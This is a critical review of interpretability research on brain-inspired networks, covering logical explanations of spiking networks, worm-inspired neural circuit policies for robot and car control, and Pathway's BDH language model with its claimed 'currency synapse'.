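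If a neuron has a threshold of 2 and three inputs, a, b and c, each with a weight of 1, and its voltage starts at zero, it fires exactly when (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c) is true. If one unit of voltage is left from the previous step, a single spike is enough, and the statement becomes a or b or c. Kar and colleagues prove that statements of this kind reproduce the network's behaviour exactly.

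An explanation is then a set of pixel values, on or off, that guarantees the network's output at a given step whatever the other pixels are. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any pixel breaks the guarantee. To find such a set, the program starts with all 784 pixels of a digit image and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it uses an automatic solver to check whether the output is still guaranteed, and puts the pixel back if it isn't.

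The first encoding listed every combination of inputs that could make a neuron fire. These lists grow quickly. A neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10 has 184,756 combinations of exactly ten inputs. Computing one explanation took 6 to 11 hours on average for networks with 8 to 32 hidden units that told apart the digits 1, 5 and 9. An encoding that lets the solver add whole numbers directly cut this to 3 to 8 minutes. For networks with 32 to 128 hidden units that recognised all ten digits, an explanation took between 16 minutes and an hour.

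The explanations are long, containing on average 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels for three digits and 280 to 437, or 36% to 56% of the image, for ten. Such a list shows which pixels were enough for the answer but gives little idea of why. It also covers only a single time step and leaves out the pixels of earlier steps, which shaped the voltages at that moment. The restrictions also lower accuracy. The best ten-digit network scored 92.2%, well below De Laet and colleagues' small digit network.

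For comparison, Kar and colleagues ran SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes from a sample of possible inputs, without looking inside the network. With 10,000 samples, 57% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no working connection to the hidden layer and so could not have affected anything. With a million samples, the share was 37%. The logical method can never make this mistake. The result depends on the score above which the team counted a pixel as relevant, and it concerns one type of error, but it is a clear case of a widely used tool giving false explanations of a spiking network.

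### Groups of neurons that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals* applies a method from neuroscience to a spiking ResNet18 with 11.2 million parameters, which classifies CIFAR-100 photographs in four time steps with 72.2% accuracy. The researchers recorded each neuron's activity at 40,000 moments, four for each of 10,000 test images. They then measured how often each neuron fired at the same moments as each neuron in the previous layer. They repeated the measurement on 150 copies of the recordings with shifted timing and kept the pairs whose correlation was far above that baseline. Between 7% and 14% of pairs passed, depending on the layers.

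These partners form the neuron's group, and the method plots the chance that the neuron fires against how many members of its group fire together. For many neurons the curve stays flat and then rises steeply, like the activation function in most ordinary networks. The rise begins only in the rarest 8% or so of events, when roughly 5% to 16% of the group fires at once. Knowing which members fired improved predictions only slightly over knowing how many did. In the last layer, a neuron's firing reliably indicated its preferred class only when much of its group was active.

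This follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the members for firing along with the neuron, so the neuron is bound to fire more when many of them do. The researchers report that the curves were stable over four batches of images, but these were the same images they had used to define the groups. As a control, they shuffled the weights within each layer, and the characteristic curves disappeared. But shuffling also left fewer than 40% of neurons active in one pair of layers and fewer than 10% in another, against about 90% in the trained network, and this drop in activity alone could have destroyed many of the groups.

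The researchers say they still need to test the groups by intervening on them. Until then, the groups are better suited to monitoring than to explanation. Under adversarial images, the curves of neurons that carry little information about the class shifted more than those of informative neurons, and the team trained a simple classifier to detect such images from the groups' activity. Similarly, Mazurek, Caputa and colleagues (2026) found in *Operational manifolds in spiking neural networks* that neurons fired more synchronously as the input was corrupted, so the spread of correlations can reveal a noisy input without labelled data.

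### A stand-in network

Another approach is to train an ordinary network to imitate the spiking one, then explain the ordinary network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, Jung's thesis at Auckland University of Technology, does this by applying SHAP to a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. On records of network traffic, the imitating perceptron identified malicious features with up to 87% accuracy, and its explanations resembled those from a separately trained perceptron. On data about individuals' depression, it identified anxiety and diet as the main triggers, in line with established benchmarks.

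The weakness is that SHAP explains the stand-in, not the spiking network. On any input where the two disagree, SHAP explains a decision that the spiking network did not make. Task accuracy does not measure how often this happens, so the two networks' outputs would have to be compared on new inputs. Even if they always agreed, they might reach their answers in different ways. Jung concludes that spiking networks can perform competitively without losing interpretability, but the interpretable part of this system is the non-spiking stand-in.

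### Whether spikes help or hinder

Kar and colleagues make the most precise argument that spikes make a network easier to explain. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so they can be written directly in logic, and a solver can then prove things about the network. But ordinary networks with binary weights and outputs have the same property, and other researchers had already derived logical explanations for them. Six of the twelve networks the team trained ran for a single time step, where a spiking unit without a leak is just a binary threshold unit. The team chose spiking networks because they are the more general case, not because they are easier to explain. Each extra time step adds another set of variables and makes the task harder, so the team avoided timing codes.

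A second argument is that spiking networks are mostly silent, which leaves fewer active units to examine. The spiking ResNet18 sent about 0.07 spikes per neuron per image, which is still more than 500 spikes per image in a layer of 8,192 neurons. Sparse activity does seem to help people understand a network, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with language models, but those models did not spike.

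Explicit timing might help more, because it can show when a piece of evidence took effect. Kim and Panda joined two photographs into one image and found that the network's activity covered both objects in the early steps and later settled on the one that matched its answer. For sensor data, Nguyen and colleagues' maps show which reading mattered and when. An ordinary recurrent network also processes a sequence step by step, though, so a map over time does not require spikes.

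Explanations also get larger when they have to cover spike timing. Bitar and colleagues used a code that gives each pixel one spike somewhere in 256 time steps, so a 32 × 32 grey image has 1,024 values but 262,144 places where a spike could fall. To show the explanation as a picture, the method has to collapse it back into two dimensions, which loses some information about timing.

A spike can also be hard to explain because a unit carries its voltage over from step to step, so the cause may lie several steps back or even in an earlier input. Mazurek and colleagues compared networks that reset their voltages after each image with networks that did not, and found that without a reset one image interfered with the next, especially when each image lasted only a few steps. A chip that processes a continuous stream has no obvious moment at which to reset.

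Xu and colleagues showed that the success of an adversarial attack on a spiking network depends heavily on the choice of surrogate gradient. SNN-Grad also uses surrogate gradients, so its maps may depend on that choice too.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

The direct way to settle the question is to run the same interpretability method on a spiking network and its matched control, then compare how well the explanations predict each network's behavior. Four searches of the arXiv preprint server and one of the PubMed medical research database found no such study. A wider web search might find one.

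*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) comes closest to explaining what a trained spiking network does. It compares spiking networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture by measuring how differently each network represents one class and all the others. On a set of images with two classes, this difference rose sharply early in the spiking network's training, and the network's performance improved later. The measure shows how well a network tells classes apart but does not identify what any part of the network does.

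Kim and Panda compared a spiking network with an ordinary one but used a different method on each. Jung applied SHAP to both of the networks being compared, but neither of them spikes. There is no technical obstacle to using the same method on a spiking network and an ordinary one. De Laet and colleagues note that black-box methods such as LIME and RISE, which alter the input and record the output, work on spiking networks without changes. SVEBI is adapted from a method for ordinary networks, so a team could run the two versions on a spiking VGG19 and a quantized one and compare the effects of ablation. The results should be the same if the spiking network merely unrolls the quantized one's numbers over time, so the comparison would be informative for networks that use the timing of their spikes.

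Work on explaining spiking networks has been much smaller in scale than work on ordinary language models. The logic solver worked on networks of at most 128 hidden units, and Temporal Spike Attribution on layers of at most 100. The largest networks examined were image classifiers, the spiking ResNet18 and VGG19, and none of these teams explained a spiking language model. For ordinary language models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes them as networks with one hidden layer, many times wider than the layer under study, that learn to rebuild its activity with few units active at once. In 2024, Anthropic trained such autoencoders with up to 34 million units on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Researchers then test the units by intervening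 on the model, for instance by copying activity from one run into another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such causal tests as essential, because a plausible label for a unit proves little. These methods also have serious problems. The 2025 paper reports that common automatic scores for the units do not separate a trained language model from one with random weights, so a high score alone would also be poor evidence in work on spiking networks.

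## Small controllers modelled on the worm's nervous system

The tools for explaining spiking networks work on networks that have already been trained. Researchers at TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT instead tried to build robot controllers small enough for a person to inspect every unit. They based the controllers on the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil worm with 302 neurons and about 8,000 synapses.

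### A touch reflex that parks a robot

When someone taps the worm's dish, the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Touch sensors at its front and rear pass the signal through interneurons to two competing command neurons, AVB, which drives the worm forwards, and AVA, which drives it backwards.

Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, turned this circuit into a controller for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They kept the wiring, fed the pole's angle and the cart's position to the sensory neurons, and used the forward and backward motor neurons to push the cart in either direction. They then set the connection strengths and neuron properties by random search, keeping a change if the controller did better. With new settings, the same circuit drove a simulated car up a hill and parked a real wheeled robot.

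*Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the worm's wiring helped by comparing its circuit of 11 neurons and 28 synapses with random circuits of the same size. The worm's circuit averaged 866 on the pole task and the random ones 138. On a harder task, making a simulated animal run, the scores were 2,891 and 1,743. But the only rule for the random circuits was that no connection could end at a sensor, so some may have lacked a useful path from the sensors to the motors. Random circuits with the same layers as the worm's would be a stricter control.

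Hasani and colleagues also call the circuit interpretable. While the robot parked, AVA was most active in right turns and AVB in left turns. This is partly because the researchers had connected AVA to the motor neuron for turning right and AVB to the one for turning left.

### Liquid units

Most neurons in *C. elegans* do not spike. Their voltage changes smoothly, and they pass on graded signals. The controllers copy this, so they are recurrent networks with unusual units, and their results are not evidence for or against spikes.

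For a neuron with one input, the 2018 model is

C dV/dt = G (V_leak − V) + g (E − V).

Here G is the leak conductance, and g is the synaptic conductance, which rises with the sending neuron's voltage. E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the cell. Because g multiplies V, an active input also makes the voltage change faster, since current now flows through two sets of channels instead of one.

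The general form is the liquid time-constant unit, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, write, in slightly simplified notation, as

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A.

The unit's activity is x, its input is I, τ is its time constant without input, and A is the level towards which input pulls it. The function f is learned. If f is positive and constant, the unit's time constant becomes τ/(1 + τf), and its activity settles at A × τf/(1 + τf). With τ = 1 second and A = 1, an f of 1 gives a time constant of 0.5 seconds and a final activity of 0.5, and an f of 9 gives 0.1 seconds and 0.9. The unit therefore responds quickly to strong input and averages over a longer period when the input is weak.

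By contrast, a leaky integrate-and-fire unit has the same time constant whatever its input. But input-dependent memory is not unique to units modelled on the worm. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design from the 1990s, has learned gates that let the input control how quickly each unit forgets.

### From the reflex to a general design

The worm's reflex circuit has few sensors and motor neurons, so the researchers stopped copying it and designed their own circuits. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020) describes a parking controller with 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters, built by hand from small wiring patterns found in the worm. Each neuron's function is known because the designers chose it.

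The next design, the neural circuit policy, keeps only the worm's general layout. Sensory neurons connect to interneurons, interneurons to command neurons, and command neurons to motor neurons. A simple procedure draws the connections:

- Each sensory neuron and interneuron connects to a fixed number of randomly chosen neurons in the next layer, and each connection is excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability.
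- Any neuron left without input receives the average number of connections from the layer before.
- The command neurons also receive random connections from one another, which form loops.
- Each motor neuron receives input from a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.

None of the networks' individual connections come from the worm, unlike those in simulations built on its complete wiring diagram. The code page for the later driving study, *Neural Circuit Policies*, describes the networks as "loosely inspired" by the worm's nervous system. Training uses backpropagation through time, so the learning rule is not biological either.

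### The 2020 driving study

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used this design to steer a car. Convolutional layers turned each camera image into 32 numbers, which served as the sensory neurons. The controller had 19 neurons (12 interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron) and 253 synapses. It learned to imitate a human driver.

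The comparisons come from Hasani's thesis, which contains an earlier manuscript of the study. The table shows the average squared error on recorded drives on public roads around Boston, where lower is better.

| Network | Controller units | Controller parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 19 | 1,065 | 3.22 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,897 | 3.17 |
| Continuous-time recurrent network | 64 | 6,273 | 3.43 |
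| LSTM | 19 | about 4,000 | 3.38 |
| Feedforward convolutional network | – | 5,068,900 in the whole network | 4.28 |
| Liquid units, wired at random | 19 | – | 5.19 |
| Liquid units, fully connected | 19 | – | 5.18 |

The error varied so much between the ten test sets (standard deviation about 4 to 5) that there is practically no difference between the first four networks. The layered wiring clearly helped the liquid units, since both other versions did much worse, even on the training data. But a 19-unit LSTM did almost as well without any wiring taken from biology.

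The researchers then tested the main networks on a private track without lane markings. No network trained on public roads drove well there, so they retrained each one on 94 minutes of driving on the track. They set the speed at 4.5 metres per second, added random noise to the camera images and counted how often a person had to steer the car back onto the road. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.55 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The neural circuit policy left the road least often as the noise increased, although each network drove only two or three laps at each noise level.

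It was also the smoothest, meaning that the largest change in a neuron's activity from one moment to the next was smaller than in the other networks. As Hasani describes it, the calculation does not adjust for the range of each neuron's activity, so neurons with a narrow range would automatically look smoother.

A difference in training makes the robustness result harder to interpret. All the recurrent networks had camera layers of the same design, but the researchers trained the neural circuit policy's camera layers with a learning rate 20 times lower than the other networks' camera layers. Camera layers that change slowly may learn different features and respond differently to noise. Training an LSTM's camera layers at the same low rate would show how much of the robustness came from the controller.

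### Whether the 19 neurons explain the driving

Hasani said in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that larger deep learning models could not match this. The study's evidence was attention maps and plots of single neurons.

The attention maps highlighted the road's horizon for the neural circuit policy and the roadside for the LSTM, whose maps also changed with the lighting. As noise increased, the neural circuit policy's maps changed least. These maps describe only the camera layers, which have 79,420 parameters, about 75 times as many as the controller. The method multiplies together the average activity of successive layers and does not use the steering command, so, like the Spike Activation Map, it shows where the network is active, not necessarily what made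 the car turn. Each map also covers only one decision.

The plots of single neurons come closer to an explanation. They colour the track by how active each neuron was at each point. One interneuron was active in left turns and another in right turns, and one command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. The neurons' activity also had a simple overall pattern, with a single combination of the neurons accounting for 92% of the variation, compared with 51% in the LSTM, 60% in the continuous-time network and 83% in the convolutional network.

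A neuron that is active during left turns may not cause them, and Hasani's account includes no test in which the researchers silenced neurons to check. The 32 numbers that enter the controller also have no known meaning, so a person can see that an interneuron is active in a left turn but not what in the image activated it.

Small size may account for much of the readability. A person can look through plots of all 19 neurons, and because the network's only output is the steering command, its neurons have little else to represent. The LSTM that drove the car had 64 units. The 19-unit LSTM would be the matched control, but the researchers tested it only on recorded drives and did not plot its neurons on the track.

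### Scoring neurons by strategy

Wang and colleagues came closer to such a control by training six kinds of small network, with similar numbers of units, to balance a pendulum, make a simulated animal run and drive a simulated car from camera images. The team included Hasani and Daniela Rus, who had helped develop the worm-inspired design.

For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from variables such as the car's speed and distance from the centre of the lane. Each path through the tree is a short rule, for instance "right of centre and heading further right", which they treat as a strategy. They then measured how much each neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about whether each strategy is in use. Their main score takes the gap between the most informative neuron and the second most informative, divides it by the total uncertainty about the strategy, and averages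 the result over all strategies. For example, if the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and the best neuron removes 0.6 bits and the next best 0.2, that strategy scores 0.4. A high average means that single neurons, rather than groups, represent the strategies.

| Network | Pendulum | Running | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 |
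| Gated recurrent unit | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| Recurrent network based on differential equations | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 |
| Closed-form liquid network | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected network | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 |

The neural circuit policy scored highest on all three tasks. Its score in driving was twice that of the second-place LSTM, but its lead in running was only 15%. The result depends somewhat on the decision tree settings, as the fully connected network came first on the pendulum task under one of the five settings tried. The driving scores include no measure of variation between training runs. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because each of its units holds two related values. If the researchers counted these as separate cells, the second-best cell would often be the other value in the best cell's unit.

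Modularity measures whether each neuron specialises in one strategy. In driving, the LSTM scored highest, at 0.985, and the neural circuit policy scored 0.977.

The closed-form network uses a version of the liquid unit without the sparse wiring, and it had the second-lowest driving score. This suggests that the wiring mattered more than the units. If so, the result fits the findings that sparsity makes language models easier to explain. Testing whether the wiring mattered more would require an LSTM with the same sparse wiring, which Wang and colleagues did not include.

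They tested their explanations by removing neurons from the neural circuit policy that drove the car. Its decision trees suggested that three of the eight command neurons were unimportant. Two mainly tracked the car's speed, and the third showed no relation to the situation. With any one of these three removed, the car still covered at least 97% of the distance safely. Removing any one of the other five reduced this to between 3% and 29%. This is stronger evidence than the plots from 2020, because the researchers used the explanation to identify neurons that could be removed with little effect. However, they did not report the same test for the other designs, and it shows which neurons matter but not exactly what each one does.

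Wang and colleagues also showed ten people a camera image and the rules taken from the neurons, then asked them which of two steering angles the car would use. The participants were right 64.8% of the time with rules from the neural circuit policy and 60.3% with rules from the other networks, a difference smaller than the spread in either group. They found the rules helpful in 97% of cases for the neural circuit policy and 81% for the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules help people, since guessing would give 50%. But the participants could also see the road, and no group saw only the image, so we can't tell how much the rules added.

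### Closed-form versions and larger models

A liquid unit is slow to run because a computer has to solve its equation in small steps. The driving controller needed six steps for every camera frame. *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* replaces the solver with a formula that blends two learned values, using a gate that depends on the input and the elapsed time. The resulting network is faster, but in the scores above it lost the sparse design's advantage in readability.

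Researchers still use the small versions, and some still describe them as interpretable. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, cite the earlier work as showing that chemical synapses in a sparse design give interpretable dynamics. Stanusoiu (2025), in *Modeling System Dynamics*, instead aims for good control, using liquid and closed-form networks as memory for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

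In 2023, Hasani, Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini founded Liquid AI, a company that builds general-purpose models. Its first language models, released in 2024, had from 1.3 billion to 40 billion parameters, and a second generation in 2025 combined short convolutions with attention. The company promoted the models mainly for their speed and low memory use. They do not have the four-layer wiring of the driving controller.

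In an early test at a larger scale, Wang and colleagues applied their method to 128 units of a transformer trained on the running task. The transformer scored 0.167, within the range of the small networks, but its units produced far more rules than a person could easily follow. The researchers suggested grouping the units to shorten the list of rules, and left open whether this would lose information.

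## The Dragon Hatchling: a language model with readable synapses

A person can inspect a 19-neuron controller one neuron at a time, but even a small language model has tens of thousands of units. In September 2025, the company Pathway published a design called BDH that it says stays readable at that size. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) describe BDH as a network in which single connections between neurons stand for recognisable concepts, such as currencies. They also claim that it predicts text as well as a transformer of the same size and shows one way the brain could handle language.

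### Fixed connections and fast ones

BDH has two sets of connections. Training determines the strengths of the first, which then stay fixed, like the weights of any network. The second set starts at zero and changes with every token the model processes. In Kosowski and colleagues' analogy to logic, each neuron stands for a fact and each connection for a rule that leads from one fact to another. When two facts become active one after the other, the network strengthens the rule between them and relies on it more in the rest of the text.

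The fast connections form a matrix σ, with one entry for each pair of neurons. In its simplest form, the update for each token is

σ(i, j) ← u × [σ(i, j) + y(i) × x(j)].

Here y(i) is the activity of neuron i in one layer, x(j) is the activity of neuron j in the next, and u is a number just below 1 that makes old entries fade. This is a Hebbian rule, since an entry grows only when both its neurons are active. If y(i) is 0.4 and x(j) is 0.5, the synapse gains 0.2. Ignoring the fading, when neuron j is next active at 0.5, the synapse passes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 towards neuron i.

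The same calculation is a form of attention. In a transformer, a formula called softmax turns the scores for how well the query matches each key into shares that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and multiplies each earlier value by its raw score. The sum can then be rearranged:

Σ value × (key · query) = (Σ value × keyᵀ) × query.

The bracket on the right is a matrix that the model can update once per token, so it doesn't have to store the earlier tokens. In BDH, y supplies the values and x supplies both the keys and the queries, so the bracket equals σ. In the example, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and multiplying it by the value 0.4 gives 0.1 again. The Hebbian memory and linear attention are therefore the same mechanism. Researchers have used similar matrices, called "fast weights", since the 1980s.

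BDH has more neurons than most models with linear attention, and their activity is sparser. A version with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons per layer, and their activity is never negative. The network passes the signal it reads from σ through fixed connections, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by x to get y. As a result, only about 5% of the entries of y are above zero at a typical token, although training did not penalise activity.

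The share of active neurons also depends on how predictable the text is. Kosowski and colleagues trained a four-layer model on sequences in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. In the second layer, 4% to 7.5% of neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% during the repeats.

A matrix σ for all pairs of 32,768 neurons would have more than a billion entries in every layer. BDH-GPU, the version that Pathway trains, never builds it and instead keeps a compressed matrix with 256 numbers per neuron, equal to σ multiplied by one of the model's fixed matrices. The memory has no set length, but its capacity is limited. By the paper's estimate, a layer with n neurons can tell apart somewhere between √n and n stored facts, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 180 to 33,000 for 32,768 neurons. On long texts, the model also needs the fading to keep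 stale entries from drowning out recent ones.

### Spikes on paper, graded numbers in training

The paper's abstract describes working memory that relies on "Hebbian learning using spiking neurons". The spiking neurons are part of a theoretical version of BDH, in which neurons exchange messages over a graph. If neuron i spikes at random with probability 0.4 and neuron j with probability 0.5, they spike together 20% of the time. A synapse that grows a little each time they spike together therefore grows, on average, in proportion to the product 0.4 × 0.5, as the update requires. The table compares this version with the one that Pathway trained.

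| Part | Theoretical version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's signal | Can be random spikes of 0 or 1 | Graded number, zero or above |
| Fixed connections | Separate excitatory and inhibitory links | Three dense matrices with positive and negative entries |
| Fast synapses | One value for each connected pair | 256 numbers per neuron in each layer |
| Rescaling between steps | None | Layer normalisation |
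| Learning of the fixed connections | No method tested | Backpropagation through time |

Kosowski and colleagues prove that, without layer normalisation, the trained version is a special case of the theoretical one. They also report that models generally fail to train without any layer normalisation, so the proof covers a network slightly different from the one in their experiments.

Only the memory that builds up while the model processes a text is Hebbian. Backpropagation, not a local learning rule, sets every fixed connection. In a preliminary test, the team stopped propagating errors back through time but kept backpropagation between layers. The model still learned some language but could no longer match concepts between languages. Its loss on English text, a measure of prediction error, was between 0.75 and 1.05, compared with about 0.65 for a model that predicts English without using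 the translation.

The trained equations also differ from the best-known biological rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in the order of events that strengthens a synapse. The synapse that carries signals from neuron j to neuron i grows when i was active just before j, but under the biological rule that order weakens it.

Kosowski and colleagues argue from the model's performance that Hebbian learning combined with neural circuits is sufficient for reasoning at the scale of the brain, and plausibly necessary for it. If a brain can carry out BDH's local rules, it can do whatever BDH does, so the argument for sufficiency holds for the tasks on which they tested BDH. The argument for necessity is weaker, because other mechanisms might support the same reasoning.

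### On a par with a GPT-2-style transformer

The main performance claim is that BDH rivals a GPT-2-style transformer, a 2019 design, of equal size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The main evidence comes from models of 25 to 800 million parameters trained to predict the next byte of translated European Parliament proceedings. The text alternated between a sentence and its translation, in English and Polish or English and Czech. Each model trained on 1.2 billion bytes, about three passes through the data. The transformer could look back over 4,096 stored positions, and the team tuned its dropout, a setting that limits overfitting, separately at each size.

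The comparison is reasonable but limited. The variant that matched the transformer at every size was BDH-GPU′, not the published version. It adds gates and combines the predictions of all layers, and according to Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026), it is internal to the company. The data set was only 380 megabytes, less than half a byte of distinct text for each parameter of the largest model, so the comparison at that size depends heavily on how well each design avoids overfitting. Prediction error on parliamentary text is also weak evidence of how well a model answers questions or follows instructions, and the paper does not compare BDH with a current transformer.

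### The currency synapse

The interpretability claim rests mainly on a translation model with eight layers of 49,152 neurons each, trained on English paired with Spanish, French and Portuguese. Kosowski and colleagues rebuilt part of σ from the recorded activity of the fifth layer. They searched it for entries whose values separated sentences about a concept from other sentences, and named two of these entries the "currency synapse" and the "country synapse".

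The currency synapse strengthened when a sentence mentioned a currency, in both French and English. It responded to both "livre sterling" and "British Pound", which share no words, so it was not detecting a single word. The model was trained to translate between these languages, which favors similar representations of the two phrases.

To confirm the result, the team had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. They compared the synapse's values with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every currency sentence with every politics sentence. The currency sentence had the higher value in 2,368 of the 2,500 pairs, or about 95%. If the synapse's values had the same distribution for both kinds of sentence, a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability below 10⁻¹⁴.

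The paper also reports a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86. This statistic is the share of pairs won minus the share lost, which is 0.89 for 2,368 wins. The p-value is consistent with 2,368 wins but too small for a correlation of 0.86, so the 0.86 is probably the error. The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusion.

Chance is a poor explanation for how well the synapse separates the two sets of sentences, even though the team picked it from many candidates. They searched one of the layer's four "heads", which has 12,288 neurons and thus about 151 million pairs. Multiplying the p-value by the number of pairs, a standard correction for testing many candidates, still gives about one in a million.

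### What it takes to call a synapse monosemantic

A monosemantic unit responds to one concept and nothing else. The test with 100 sentences supports the claim that the synapse responds to currencies, but it doesn't show that the synapse responds only to currencies, because the only other subject tested was politics. The synapse might respond to money in general, including budgets, fines and farm subsidies, or to any economic news. Its value is also a running total, so longer sentences could score higher whatever their subject, and the paper does not give the sentences' lengths.

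Even if a synapse separates two sets of sentences well, most of the sentences it flags in ordinary text can be false alarms. Suppose a cut-off catches 90% of currency sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and one sentence in 50 mentions a currency. In 1,000 sentences, it would flag 18 of the 20 about currencies and 98 of the other 980, so only about one flagged sentence in six would be about a currency. A better test would run the model over a large sample of ordinary text, record each time the synapse rises, even weakly, and count how many of those rises follow a mention of a currency.

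A second gap is that we don't know how many synapses are readable. Kosowski and colleagues write that they identified "a few" and name two, out of some 151 million pairs in a single head. They looked for concepts they had chosen in advance, so the search can't show what a typical synapse does. Korznikov and colleagues' method for sparse transformers, in which a second model has to predict a unit's activity from a description, would work here if applied to randomly chosen synapses. An untrained BDH should get the same test, because networks with random weights can score just as well. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, took a broader approach in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), measuring how cleanly its models separate human concepts as parameters and training data increase.

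The team also did not report what happens when someone changes the synapse. One test in a translation model would be to set the currency synapse to zero after "livre sterling" and check whether the English still contains "pound". But BDH-GPU doesn't store the synapse. For each neuron j, it stores 256 weighted sums of the synapses between j and thousands of other neurons. Many different sets of synapse values produce the same 256 sums, and the model behaves identically for all of them. A person could remove the currency synapse's contribution from the sums, but the same edit would also correspond to changing a combination of other synapses, so any effect would be hard to attribute to the currency synapse alone.

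A merging experiment is the closest the paper comes to an intervention. The team trained one model on English and Spanish, continued training one copy on French and another on Portuguese, and then joined the two copies by placing their neurons side by side. Without further training, the merged model translated into English nearly as well as the two separate copies, with losses of 0.40 from French and 0.39 from Portuguese, against 0.36 and 0.34 for the copies. When translating out of English, it mixed the languages, and its losses were 0.77 and 0.86, against 0.31 and 0.33 for the copies. The experiment shows that large groups of neurons can be combined without destroying what they do, but it does not test what any one synapse does.

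A matched transformer might have equally selective parts. The paper's comparison of designs lists "evidence of monosemantic neurons for important concepts" for transformers. Each synapse in σ reflects the product of two neurons' activity, and a search of a transformer could multiply the activity of pairs of hidden units in the same way. The 50-million-parameter transformer in the scaling experiment has 2,304 hidden units in each of 12 layers, which gives about 380 million pairs. Among that many, a search might well find a pair that separates currency sentences from political ones. One of the two neurons behind the currency synapse might also separate them just as well by itself, in which case the synapse would be no more selective than that neuron.

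The paper's appendix contains none of these tests. Its entry on the synapse experiment lists only the model's size, data and training settings.

The fixed connections also have structure, but their meaning is even less clear. In a model with 24 million parameters, the team multiplied two of the learned matrices to get the strength of the link between every pair of neurons. Among 8,192 neurons, 46,820 of about 67 million possible links stood out from the noise. These links formed clusters, with a few neurons connected to many others. The pattern developed without any training rule designed to produce it, but the team does not say what the clusters do.

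### Replications, criticism and a larger model

Pathway has since strengthened its claim without adding a test. In its August 2026 account, it presents the same currency synapse and the same p-value as "proof of interpretability" and suggests that users could watch synapses in real time to diagnose unexpected behaviour. Pathway's *BDH Explainer* adds that interpretability comes from the architecture and not from explanations added afterwards. However, the researchers found the currency synapse by searching a trained model and then named it, so this explanation was also added afterwards.

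An independent run from the same month confirmed that other people can train the design. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes training a version with 25.3 million parameters on 100 million bytes of Polish. The loss fell from 5.6, about what guessing among 256 possible bytes gives, to 1.41, and the model wrote grammatically plausible sentences. The run included no transformer for comparison and no search for concept synapses, so it tests neither the performance claim nor the interpretability claim. The note calls the paper's probes compelling but not a complete benchmark, and recommends that anyone repeating the synapse experiment choose the concepts in advance, include negative controls and train several models from different random starts.

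The page on *The Dragon Hatchling* in Alex Knowledge Base, a personal research wiki, collects objections to the paper from online discussions. Commenters asked for ablations to show which ingredient matters: the sparse positive activity, the multiplication by x, the shared weights or the use of x for both keys and queries. They also asked for newer baselines and objected to phrases such as "missing link" and "biologically plausible". Another complaint concerns Pathway's later report of solving 97.4% of about 250,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. The company's public code does not reproduce this result, which came from an internal version.

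The requested ablations matter most for interpretability. Sparse activity makes transformers easier to explain even without Hebbian memory, so BDH's synapses could be readable entirely because its neurons are sparsely active. Kosowski and colleagues attribute the synapses' selectivity to sparse activity. Training a BDH with dense activity, and a transformer with activity as sparse as the original BDH's, would show how much the synaptic memory contributes.

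The latest model in the family, BDH-CQ, has 150 million parameters, about four times as many as the model with the currency synapse. It works on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few before-and-after examples. According to Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ*, it solved 29.4% of the public puzzles with two attempts at each, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. A small OpenAI model scored 34.2% at 57 times the cost. Independent evaluators reproduced BDH-CQ's score.

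*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes the design as "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative", a more modest claim than the 2025 paper's. The system that earned the score also includes steps that transform the input and build and rank candidate answers, so the network is responsible for only part of the result. The independent evaluators checked only the system's answers, not its synapses.

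## What a complete wiring diagram does and does not explain

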